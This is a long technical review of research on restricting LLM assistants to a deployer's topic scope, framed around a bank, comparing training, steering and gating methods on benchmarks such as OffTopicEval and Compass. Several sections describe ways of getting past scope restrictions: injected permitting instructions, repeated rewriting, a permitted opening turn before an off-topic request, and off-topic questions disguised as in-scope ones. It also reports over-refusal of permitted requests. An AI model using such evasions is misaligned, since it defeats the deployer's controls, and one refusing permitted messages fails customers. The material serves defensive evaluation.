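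Conversely, circuit breakers were strong when the rejected examples came from few task types and often weakened as variety grew, perhaps because it is hard to change the direction of the activations for many different tasks at once. Zou and colleagues argued that a developer only needs to cover "a well defined set" of harmful outputs, whatever prompts might lead to them. That argument is weaker for scoping because off-topic answers don't form a well-defined set.

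The method is also hard to tune. A small change in the number of training steps could change the results drastically, and the best layers to target differed between models. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied rejected examples are hard to get. The probe worked when the rejected examples had little variety, but it did poorly on smaller models and often declined permitted tasks.

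A second experiment is closer to a bank's needs, because a bank's scope is narrower than "summarisation". The researchers permitted a single task, such as summarising news, and counted other kinds of summary as off-topic. All the trained methods worked when the rejected examples included other summaries. Without those examples, only the probe and the two circuit-breaker methods still did well. But when other summaries were the *only* rejected examples, both circuit-breaker methods did very badly on more distant tasks. A bank should probably include both nearby topics, such as index funds, and distant ones, such as recipes, among its rejected examples.

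Yunis and colleagues also tried to get past the restrictions, for instance by adding a second set of instructions that permitted the rejected task, or by having another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The system prompt and fine-tuning held up poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, but no method was "even close to perfect". Circuit breakers may have been harder to get around because they had changed the activations throughout the prompt, whereas fine-tuning and preference optimisation had changed them only near the end. One of the simplest attacks began a conversation with a permitted request and its answer, then asked for something off-topic. In the sentiment-analysis experiment, this weakened even the probe's rejection of unseen tasks.

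### Dialogues with planted distractors

Those models learn one fixed scope. NVIDIA's *CantTalkAboutThis*, the source of the NemoGuard classifier's training data, instead trained assistants to follow whatever scope the system prompt describes, throughout a conversation.

The researchers had a language model invent 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as health, insurance and travel. For each scenario, the model wrote detailed instructions for a chatbot and two conversations that followed them, for a total of 1,080 dialogues. It then wrote five "distractors" for each dialogue, which are user messages meant to draw the chatbot off topic. For example, after the chatbot confirms a flight, the user might ask how to get a pilot's licence. In the training data, the chatbot answers every distractor with a fixed refusal.

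They produced one version of the data with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, a smaller open model. They trained a 43-billion-parameter model on each version and tested both models on the held-out banking dialogues. In the table, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the synthetic distractors, and the last column covers the test with human-written distractors.

| Model | Synthetic distractors refused | Human-written distractors refused | Permitted messages declined |
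|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 53% | 0.3% |
| Mixtral | 47% | 5% | 0% |
| 43B model, before training | 23% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 43B model, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's dialogues | 99% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 43B model, trained on Mixtral's dialogues | Over 99% | 95% | 3.3% |

Training helped a great deal in an unfamiliar field, but every model refused fewer distractors when people had written them. The drop was smallest for the model trained on Mixtral's dialogues, but that model also refused more permitted messages. Mixtral had often written permitted questions as distractors, and the filter that removed them may have missed some. If 2% of a bank's messages were off-topic, about 75% of refusals by the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's dialogues would be correct, compared with 37% for the model trained on Mixtral's.

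The human-written distractors are harder partly because they stay closer to the conversation. In one scenario, where a customer is closing a bank account, the synthetic distractor asks about trends in digital payments, while the human-written one asks how many of the customer's transactions are pending. The human-written question breaks the scenario's instructions, but most banks would want their assistant to answer it. When GPT-4o sorted the distractors by the rule they broke, about half of the human-written ones broke rules about the conversation's flow or tone, not its subject. The drop therefore shows that the models had trouble with subtle instructions in general, and it may overstate how often they would answer questions that a bank would actually consider out of scope.

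Training didn't seem to harm the models' other abilities. NVIDIA added the dialogues to the general training data of a 15-billion-parameter model, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, rose from 7.26 to 7.42 out of 10. Most of the gain came from answers to follow-up questions. Later, *Aegis2.0* (2025) combined the dialogues with safety data to train content filters, labelling the distractors as unsafe.

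### Off-topic turns late in a conversation

The researchers inserted distractors at different points in 20 of the banking conversations. The untrained 43B model engaged with 22% of distractors at the first turn and 86% at the ninth. GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose only from 14% to 19%, and the trained model's from zero to 2%. A bank that tests its assistant only with opening messages could therefore miss most of the assistant's failures.

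More recent work suggests that long conversations are still a problem. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep following users' instructions in simulated conversations. Accuracy on a single instruction fell by more than 11% as the conversation grew, and by more than 40% when the model had several to follow at once. These instructions came from users, but a scope rule is similar because the model must also follow it in every reply.

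System prompts also contain many rules besides the scope. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, found an average of about five checkable rules in prompts for real assistants. When they increased the number of rules in one prompt from 1 to 20, the share of tests passed fell towards zero for all five models, including two reasoning models. To test whether a model could be drawn away from its job, they also placed 5 to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, earlier in the conversation. Fine-tuning on data built from 1,850 prompts for real assistants improved adherence considerably but didn't make it reliable.

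To identify a late distractor, a model has to detect that the subject has changed. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations together and tested whether ten models could identify the switches. On question-and-answer conversations, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B. For most models, later switches were harder to detect. Llama also marked earlier turns as still relevant at 88% of the switches, including some it had correctly identified.

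Detecting a change of subject isn't enough to enforce a scope, however. A customer who moves from a lost card to a late payment has changed the subject but is still within the bank's policy, while one who drifts from savings rates to index funds may leave it without an obvious switch. External classifiers also have difficulty with long conversations. *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) points out that many can read only 512 tokens, and proposes a lighter statistical model that weights each sentence of the conversation by its importance.

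### Steering instead of retraining

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The deployer computes the average difference between the model's activations when it refuses and when it answers, then adds this "refusal vector" to the activations while the model writes its reply. The vector makes the model more likely to refuse any request, including permitted ones, so the system still has to decide when to add it.

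In *EnSToM*, Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) applied steering to the banking dialogues from *CantTalkAboutThis*. With only a system prompt, Llama 2 7B refused 28% of distractors and answered 94% of permitted messages. Adding the steering vector at a fixed strength raised the refusal rate for distractors to 80% but lowered the answer rate for permitted messages to 70%.

Their solution makes the strength depend on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At layer 16, distractors tended to produce lower entropy than permitted messages did. The strength C is calculated from the entropy H:

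C = 1.5 / (1 + exp(5(H − 7.5)))

An entropy of 7.0 gives a strength of 1.39, and an entropy of 8.0 gives 0.11. With this adjustment, the model refused 71% of distractors and answered 89.5% of permitted messages. This is a better balance, but the entropies of the two groups overlap, and about 40% of permitted messages still received a strength of 1 or more. The trained 43B model refused 99% of similar distractors, but it was much larger and learned from far more examples.

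Refusal vectors computed from education, health or insurance dialogues worked almost as well on banking as one computed from banking dialogues. The vector therefore seems to represent refusal in general, while the entropy score determines what is off-topic. Some labels are also doubtful. In a scenario about applying for a personal loan, one distractor is a question about how a credit score is calculated, which a bank might well want its assistant to answer.

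Steering may be most useful when examples are scarce. *Steering to Say No* (2026) compared steering with fine-tuning on 200 examples, using models that handle both images and text. The steered models refused more out-of-scope questions than the fine-tuned ones in 41 of 48 settings. Models given a restricted role through instructions sometimes refused almost none.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a "condition vector" to decide when to add a refusal vector to the model's activations. The researchers compute the condition vector by contrasting the activations for prompts on one subject with those for prompts on other subjects. If a new request matches it too weakly, the system adds the refusal vector. A deployer can therefore describe the permitted subject and refuse everything else, as an allowlist requires. The method also refused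 requests in four categories not used to compute the vectors, including gambling and financial advice.

The model refused a larger share of off-topic requests when the permitted subject was more distinct from the others, as measured by the distance between their prompts' embeddings. For example, a model restricted to legal opinions let through more off-topic requests than one restricted to hate speech, which is more distinct from the other categories. A bank's permitted subjects are close to investing, insurance and tax, so this method would probably be weakest on the requests the bank most needs to decline.

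## Adjacent topics and off-topic requests disguised as permitted ones

A bank's topic filter can wrongly accept both a question about putting savings in an index fund and a coding request disguised as a banking question, but for different reasons. Bank staff may disagree about whether the savings question is in scope, but they would agree that writing a function to reverse a linked list is not, even if the customer relates it to card payments.

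A clearer policy helps with adjacent topics but does little against disguised off-topic requests, which the policy already clearly excludes. To catch those, the deployer has to work out what answer the user wants or check the answer before sending it.

### How OffTopicEval disguises its questions

OffTopicEval provides the most detailed evidence on disguised requests. Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a banking helper, a medical appointment scheduler and a recruitment bot. Each prompt describes the assistant's role, lists what it may and may not do, warns against manipulation and includes a standard refusal.

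Lei and colleagues took the off-topic questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to international law. They kept 3,351 short factual questions, and every assistant receives the same ones in plain form. Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote each question for each assistant, placing it inside a task from that assistant's field without changing the answer. For example, a fraction to convert became a figure in a customer's transaction. This produced 70,371 disguised questions in English, and translations into Chinese and Hindi brought the total to 211,113.

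Two automatic checks suggest that the rewriting preserved the questions. Mistral 24B compared the core content of the two versions and found a match in 98.55% of cases. Where both versions were multiple-choice, about 99% kept the same answer. But when five models answered both versions of the banking helper's questions, each model's two answers agreed only 73% to 77% of the time, and accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points lower on the rewritten versions. The extra text may have distracted the models, but the rewriting may also have changed the meaning of some questions.

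GPT-5 wrote 50 multiple-choice questions per assistant to represent permitted requests. Three people checked them against the assistant's policy, and the final set includes only those all three considered in scope. The test therefore measures false refusals only on clearly permitted questions.

Lei and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of some questions. The disguised versions lay closer to the scheduler's permitted questions than the plain ones did, though the groups didn't merge. The disguised questions would probably be harder for a distance detector to reject, but the benchmark tests assistants that follow a system prompt, so it doesn't show how many such a detector would miss.

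### What a score of 77.77 means

The benchmark combines three rates into one score. Let A be the percentage of permitted questions accepted, and R the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of permitted English questions. It refused 99.32% of plain off-topic ones and 28.70% of those disguised as permitted. The mean of the two refusal rates, R, is (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01, and the score, the harmonic mean of R and the acceptance rate, is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

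The harmonic mean is zero for an assistant that refuses everything or accepts everything, but it penalizes answering disguised questions much less. A model that answered 71% of them still scored 77.77. An assistant that answered all of them but handled every permitted and plain off-topic question correctly would score 66.7. Mistral 24B had the highest English score in the main comparison of open models, 79.96, although it declined 27% of permitted questions. A bank choosing a model should look separately at the rates for permitted, plain off-topic and disguised questions.

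### Results for open and closed models

The main comparison covers two open models from each of six families. On average they accepted 88% of permitted English questions and refused 70% of plain off-topic ones, but only 26% of disguised ones. The best closed models did far better:

| Model | Permitted accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
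| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 handle permitted questions almost equally well, but GPT-5 answered more than a third of the off-topic questions disguised as permitted ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 answered fewer than one in twenty. A bank that tested only plain off-topic questions would have ranked GPT-5 slightly higher.

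Unlike most models, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses ten times as many disguised questions as plain ones. The plain exam questions look harmless, but the disguised versions also press the assistant to answer, and some models may refuse because of that pressure. The benchmark therefore measures the combined effect of disguise and pressure, and a customer who mentions card payments in a coding request without pressing for an answer might get a different result.

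Even the high scores don't rule out failure. Lei and colleagues altered an off-topic request further and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus to answer a coding question. They withheld the details, and two demonstrations are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

### Language and the wording of the system prompt

Several models refused more disguised questions in Hindi than in English. Qwen-3 235B's refusal rate rose from 29% in English to 40% in Chinese and 62% in Hindi, while its acceptance of permitted questions barely changed. Since Llama wrote the disguises in English, translation may have made them less convincing. Other models refused more questions of every kind. Mistral 24B rejected 97% of disguised questions in Hindi but accepted only 49% of permitted ones. Language also affected undisguised questions. Llama 3.3 70B refused 70% of them in English and about 55% in Chinese and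 Hindi.

The combined scores for the Gemma and Phi models in Chinese and Hindi are unreliable. For example, Gemma-3 12B's published score in Chinese is 13.9, but combining its three rates gives 38.9.

Lei and colleagues tested the system prompts by adding their eight sections one at a time. With the first four, which cover the assistant's role and its permitted and forbidden behaviour, Mistral 24B refused 31% of disguised questions. Adding the fifth, which in the published prompts is the warning about manipulation, raised this to 72%. But the share of permitted questions it accepted fell from 88% to 82%, and to 72% with the full prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same section raised refusals of undisguised off-topic questions from 33% to 73%, but the model refused at most 5% of disguised ones with any version of the prompt. A bank should therefore test such a warning on its chosen model and check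 for false refusals.

### When reasoning helps

Some models can write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. This made most of the Qwen-3 models worse at spotting disguised questions, though one might expect it to help. Each cell below gives the share of plain English questions refused, then the share of disguised questions refused.

| Qwen-3 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
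| 32B | 97% / 17% | 38% / 4% |
| 30B | 82% / 24% | 100% / 93% |
| 14B | 99% / 16% | 61% / 5% |
| 8B | 99% / 46% | 48% / 6% |
| 4B | 60% / 9% | 92% / 49% |

Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify accepting a request. That can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning helped the 4B model a good deal and made the 30B model one of the best in the study.

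The two exceptions may reflect differences in training as much as the reasoning itself. The 30B and 4B sizes are listed with separate reasoning and non-reasoning models, while the other three are listed with one model each, presumably run with reasoning switched on and off. A deployer can't tell whether a model will stay on topic from the label "reasoning".

### After one off-topic answer

An assistant that has answered one off-topic question often becomes more willing to answer the next. Lei and colleagues gave models acting as a human-resources assistant a disguised off-topic question of a kind the models had previously accepted, then asked another off-topic question, either plain or disguised.

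| Model | Plain refused, before and after | Disguised refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 53% | 69% → 3% |
| Phi-4 15B | 88% → 59% | 67% → 8% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 100% → 81% | 95% → 70% |
| Mistral 24B | 100% → 99% | 93% → 29% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 98% → 99% | 74% → 23% |

The starting refusal rates for disguised questions are far above the models' averages across all 21 assistants (Llama's average is 4%), so this assistant or set-up was unusually strict, but the drops are still large. Mistral and Gemma continued to refuse nearly all plain questions after a failure, so testing with plain questions alone would have missed the drop.

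Models can also become less likely to refuse a disguised question after several permitted ones. When Lei and colleagues put permitted questions before a disguised one to the banking helper, Gemma in particular became more likely to answer it, while Qwen-3 changed little. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), which tests models on 300 business policies under adversarial conditions, likewise found that adherence to the policies fell substantially over several turns.

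If a bank's output gate catches an off-topic answer, the bank should probably remove the whole exchange from the conversation history as well as hide the answer. Otherwise the off-topic answer would still be in the assistant's context when it generates the next reply.

### Two prompt additions and their false refusals

Lei and colleagues tried two instructions that the deployer adds after the user's message. The first tells the model to reduce the message to its simplest equivalent question before deciding whether to answer. This targets disguise, because removing the banking details from a disguised coding request leaves only the request for code. The second tells the model to disregard the preceding text and return to the system prompt. Each cell below gives the share of permitted English questions the model declined, then the share of disguised off-topic questions it refused.

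| Model | No addition | Simplify the question | Return to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% / 63% | 2% / 75% | 2% / 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3% / 37% | 18% / 71% | 43% / 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% / 4% | 9% / 37% | 2% / 85% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 15% / 24% | 11% / 73% | 14% / 97% |
| Phi-4 15B | 5% / 28% | 9% / 75% | 16% / 80% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 26% / 18% | 7% / 19% | 63% / 69% |

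Telling the model to return to the system prompt worked very well for Llama and Qwen-3, with almost no increase in false refusals, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decline 43% of permitted questions. The effect also depended on language. The instruction cut Mistral 24B's acceptance of permitted questions from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi.

A small increase in false refusals can outweigh the benefit of catching more disguised requests. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are disguised requests. Asking GPT-5 to simplify each question would catch about 22 more of the 200, but also turn away about 64 more customers with permitted questions.

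Both additions also require the model to state, before responding, whether it will answer. This requirement alone may produce some of the improvement, but the experiments don't test it separately.

Lei and colleagues also tested activation steering on two assistants and three smaller models. They compared a model's activations under the real system prompt with those under an inverted one, which accepts off-topic requests and rejects permitted ones. Adding the difference strengthened the real policy. The paper's introduction describes the benefit as small, but the results are better than that:

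| Model and assistant | Permitted declined | Disguised refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, banking | 3% → 9% | 24% → 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B, scheduling | 6% → 6% | 5% → 17% |
| Phi-4 15B, banking | 6% → 6% | 66% → 74% |
| Phi-4 15B, scheduling | 31% → 31% | 57% → 73% |
| Ministral 8B, banking | 20% → 20% | 0% → 6% |
| Ministral 8B, scheduling | 23% → 35% | 0% → 39% |

Results on permitted questions got worse in only two of the six cases. But these figures come from the best layer and strength found in a search, so a bank might see smaller gains on new questions. The starting rates also suggest that each assistant was tested on only about 35 permitted questions.

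Training the models was less successful. Fine-tuning on 2,000 questions for ten assistants reduced Qwen-3 4B's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions from 60% to 3%. It doubled Gemma-3 27B's refusals of disguised questions, but reduced its refusal rate on plain ones from 94% to 54%.

### Are the disguised questions really off-topic?

Few people ask a bank's assistant multiple-choice questions about anatomy. In the incidents at Chevrolet of Watsonville and Amazon, users wanted code, recipes or explanations. Exam questions are easy to score because they have clear answers, and writing the permitted questions in the same format prevents a model from using format to distinguish them from the off-topic ones. But the format makes all the questions unlike ordinary messages, so the percentages are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a bank's assistant will fail.

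Some exam questions may also be on-topic for some assistants. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, screened each question against only one randomly chosen assistant's system prompt, but all 21 assistants then received the question. The subjects include computer security, accounting and nutrition. A security question that is off-topic for a travel assistant might be on-topic for one that handles workplace IT requests. Lei and colleagues say that a person can easily recognise the disguised questions as off-topic, but they don't report how often people agreed.

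In defining disguise, Lei and colleagues reason that a rewritten off-topic question must still be off-topic if it seeks the same information. This works for a linked list, but not when the policy depends on why someone is asking. For example, "What is 3% of 1,250?" is off-topic for a bank's assistant if it comes from a maths worksheet, but permitted if a customer wants to know the fee on a transfer. The answer is 37.50 in both cases, so a check for identical answers can't detect when a changed setting changes the verdict.

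These doubts could explain some of the failures, but they can hardly explain the difference between GPT-5's 63% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 99%, since both models received the same questions.

### Where people draw the boundary

Exam questions reveal little about adjacent topics, where the policy itself may be ambiguous. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant that explains how to use a clinical research system. Giving a user a diagnosis could break professional or regulatory rules even if the diagnosis is correct. A request for a diagnosis is clearly out of scope, but a question about how the system classifies a symptom might be harder to judge.

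*Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests such boundaries with 5,920 requests to eight simulated organisations. Each organisation has lists of permitted and forbidden subjects. The financial company, for instance, allows published details of its own products but forbids investment recommendations. Some requests are plainly permitted or plainly forbidden. Others are permitted but look forbidden, such as an urgent message about a colleague's chest pain that asks only for a hospital's phone number and entrance. The rest are indirect requests for forbidden content.

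Human reviewers with a written policy agreed with the labels on 89.4% of the permitted requests that look forbidden and on 90.3% of the off-topic requests disguised as permitted ones. A gate that shared the reviewers' judgement would therefore be marked wrong on about a tenth of these requests. This means that differences of a few points between models mean little on permitted requests that look forbidden.

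People also disagree when the criterion is narrower. Peng and colleagues asked pairs of annotators whether a document left a question unanswered. Cohen's kappa was above 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two more annotators settled the disagreements. A bank could measure disagreement the same way, by having two employees label a few hundred borderline messages. If they often disagree on questions about savings, the bank should clarify its policy before attributing errors to the gate.

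The models in Compass handled permitted requests well but rarely enforced the prohibitions. The lower rows show the same models behind a separate gate, GPT-4.1 nano, given the same policy.

| Model | Plainly permitted, answered | Permitted but looks forbidden, answered | Plainly forbidden, refused | Disguised, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 96.6% | 13.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 92.4% | 26.9% | 17.7% |
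| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 92.8% | 22.1% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 with gate | 94.7% | 37.2% | 96.7% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with gate | 94.1% | 37.6% | 96.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with gate | 93.3% | 36.9% | 96.5% | 60.6% |

The summary and discussion in Compass both give misleading refusal rates for disguised requests. The summary says that models refused 13% to 40% of "adversarial" violations, but that is the result for plainly forbidden requests, and the models refused only 3% to 20% of disguised ones. The discussion says that models with the gate refused over 96% of both kinds, but they refused only 54% to 61% of disguised requests.

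Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of disguised questions in OffTopicEval but only 18% in Choi and colleagues' test. The subjects explain part of the difference, because investment advice is much closer to a financial company's work than anatomy is. Choi and colleagues also score more strictly, counting a reply as correct only if it refuses and contains nothing forbidden. Closed models often refused at first but then supplied the forbidden content. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its results.

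The labels may also be too strict for some requests. When checking forbidden requests, Choi and colleagues ignored any match with a permitted subject. If a customer asked for a savings account's published rate and whether to choose it over shares, the sensible reply would give the rate without recommending either. The test could count that reply as a failure because it isn't a refusal.

The gate's drawback is clearer. With the gate, nearly two-thirds of the permitted requests that look forbidden got no proper answer. If 5% of a bank's permitted messages were of this kind, GPT-5 behind the gate would fail on about 8% of all permitted messages, compared with 0.4% without it. Disputed labels can't explain a loss that large. Forbidden-looking words seem to have triggered the gate, much as they triggered Carolina Guide's strict rules.

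Fine-tuning gave a better trade-off in one test. Choi and colleagues trained a model on seven of the organisations and tested it on the eighth, a telecoms company. The model went from refusing none of the disguised requests to refusing about 60%, and it still answered most permitted ones. Lei and colleagues' attempt failed, which suggests that the choice of training examples matters a lot, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason.

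### Requests with permitted and restricted parts

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested newer models on requests that deserve a partial answer. They generated policies for 30 imaginary companies and 900 requests, each governed by at least two rules. For every request, a written standard lists what the reply must include and what it must leave out. In 364 of the requests, the assistant has to answer a permitted part and omit a restricted one. The error rates on those were:

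| Model | Error rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 37.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.4% |

These figures show that adjacent material remained difficult for strong models released in 2026. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, since it also wrote the test requests. The figures aren't comparable with OffTopicEval's, because these requests combine two subjects openly instead of hiding one inside the other.

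Another model judged the replies. On a sample labelled by people, it missed 30% of real errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct replies. If those rates held for every model, GPT-5.5's true error rate would still be about 13%, because the two kinds of mistake would roughly cancel, but DeepSeek-V3.2's would rise to about 64%.

The requests are difficult because of how the rules interact. Five models made errors on 16% to 49% of all 900 requests. When Liu, Hu and colleagues rewrote the requests so that only one rule applied at a time, the error rates fell to between 2% and 4%. Requests with several unrelated rules had an error rate of 1.3%. A request to freeze a card and write a birthday poem is probably closer to the requests with unrelated rules, because its two parts are easy to separate. A question about a savings account that also invites a recommendation is harder, since a helpful explanation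 of the account can easily become advice.

The researchers looked for requests likely to make the models fail, so the rates above don't predict how often customers will encounter errors. On two models, their tests produced an error rate of 32%, while a simpler method of writing tests from the same policies produced a rate of 4%.

Real traffic gives a better idea of how common such requests are. People labelled 1,000 exchanges from one company's deployed chatbots:

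| Rules that applied | Share of exchanges | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No clear policy | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| One | 34.1% | 9.4% |
| Several | 47.6% | 29.0% |

Nearly half of the exchanges involved several rules, and those exchanges produced 79% of the errors. No clear policy applied to 18.3% of the exchanges, and reviewers found only four errors among those 183 replies. If most of those replies were answers rather than refusals, a strict allowlist would have turned away many users whom the company was content to help.

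## Rewording, new traffic and thresholds that stop holding

A labelled sample of exchanges describes a company's traffic at one moment. Afterwards, customers word their requests in new ways, new customers arrive, and the company changes what it sells.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning is a covariate shift, and it wouldn't change a good topic gate's decision. In the bank example, rewording can cause both kinds of error. With a threshold of 0.30, the gate wrongly declines the toddler message and correctly declines the index-fund question, which scored 0.40. But another customer, without trying to disguise the question, might ask, "Would the money in my savings account grow faster if it followed the stock market?" If the banking vocabulary lowered the score to 0.25, the gate would wrongly let the question through.

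### Paraphrases

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both errors on Banking77, permitting 38 intents and treating the other 39 as off-topic. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, also wrote 500 paraphrases that kept the original intents. Each gate scored a message using activations from one layer of a language model, with a threshold meant to decline about 5% of permitted requests.

| Gate | Paraphrases declined | Off-topic banking requests declined |
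|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 18% |
| Distance from the main directions of variation (PCA) | 89% | 12% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73% | 9% |
| Linear classifier | 13% | 4% |

The three distance gates were far more sensitive to changes in wording than in subject, which is the reverse of what a bank wants. The linear classifier was less affected by rewording but caught almost no off-topic requests.

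However, the two columns don't describe exactly the same gates. The researchers chose the layer for the paraphrase test using newsgroup posts as off-topic examples, which probably favoured a layer that responds to style. One model also wrote all the paraphrases, so the gates may have responded to its style, and customers' rewordings would vary more. The 4% is puzzling too, because a linear gate caught 94% of off-topic Banking77 requests in another of the paper's experiments.

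For gates that are language models, the closest evidence comes from safety guards that judge an assistant's replies. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased replies and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed a guard's verdict. Across six guards, this happened for less than 1% of the replies confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those confidently rated unsafe. Some of the higher figures may come from very few replies. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41.

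Verdicts changed more often when the paraphrases used unusual styles, imitating Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama or pirates. In these styles, they changed for 6% of the confidently safe replies with Llama Guard 3 8B and 19% with Granite Guardian 8B. Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every paraphrase of a reply a similar score, which cut the average rate of changed verdicts on ordinary paraphrases by 44% to 81%. For confidently safe replies in the unusual styles, however, the rates rose to 10% and 27%, although Pinneri and Louizos describe the benefit as carrying over to those styles. After such training, a bank with the same problem would turn away more customers who write in an unusual style, like the toddler's parent.

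A low rate of changed verdicts doesn't prove that a gate works, since a gate that accepts everything never changes its verdict. Training a guard to score each paraphrase closer to the average of its set had roughly this effect, because it pushed scores towards "safe" and reduced accuracy. Some changes also correct errors, so *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which studies how adding retrieved text to the input affects guards, separates these from changes that introduce errors.

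Few studies test topic gates this way. Chua and colleagues tested mainly in English and did not report separate scores for reworded requests. None of these studies makes a permitted request longer without changing its meaning and then checks whether a topic gate still accepts it. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that wordier requests made retrieval worse in email agents, and that replacing keyword search with a learned search model removed most of the loss. A gate that scores a question against retrieved passages, like the railway assistant's, could have the same weakness.

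### Dialect, spelling and language

Rewording is more common among some groups of customers than others, so a gate that mishandles it will refuse those groups more often. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) measured this for safety filters on image generators in *Not Safe for All*. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless image descriptions in five English dialects and ran them through the filters. A small classifier called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the descriptions in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It flagged Indian English about as often as standard American English, and Jamaican English only 8% of the time.

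To test whether any unusual text would have this effect, the researchers added random typos until each prompt had moved as far in embedding space as its dialect version. The typos had much less effect than the dialect, by up to 28 percentage points, so the filter seems to react to particular features of a dialect. The control is imperfect because the researchers measured distance with a different encoder from the filter's. Training the filter on equal numbers of examples from each variety removed the disparity.

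Dialect can also make a system more permissive. OpenAI's moderation service had a detection rate for harmful prompts that was 3 to 5 percentage points lower in African American and Jamaican English. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), phrasing the instruction in dialect reduced a model's predicted refusal rate on political prompts from 8.2% to almost zero. Intent classification is closer to topic restriction, and *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) reports that intent classifiers repeatedly do worse on dialect text than on the standard language.

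Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, sent 720 prompts to Amazon's deployed shopping assistant, Rufus, in six varieties of English, with and without capitals, punctuation and typos. Rufus gave worse answers to the minoritised dialects, and typos widened the difference. On a jacket's product page, Rufus answered "is this jacket machine washable?" with the care instructions, but answered "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets. The audit measured the quality of answers, not a gate's decisions, but for the customer the result is much the same as a refusal.

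The effect of switching languages depends on the model. According to *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the F1 score of the safety guard WildGuard on harmful replies fell from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard-8B's fell only from 78.4 to 77.2. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Lei and colleagues also found that translating off-topic questions changed how often assistants refused them. A bank that serves customers in three languages therefore needs examples of permitted questions and error rates for each language.

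### Real messages to three chatbots

In most of these tests, models or rules produced the rewording. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) instead used real customer messages, collecting the first messages that users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days. Company experts had written the training examples, trying to imitate customers. Zaera and colleagues later tested their cascade on the same three chatbots.

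| Chatbot | Messages in scope / out of scope | Best in-scope accuracy, 2020 | In-scope accuracy, 2025 cascade | Out-of-scope caught, 2025 cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | 231 / 166 | 73.5% | 75.9% | 84.0% |
| Fitness supplements | 452 / 539 | 84.0% | 83.0% | 74.4% |
| Online game | 275 / 708 | 66.5% | 55.7% | 74.8% |

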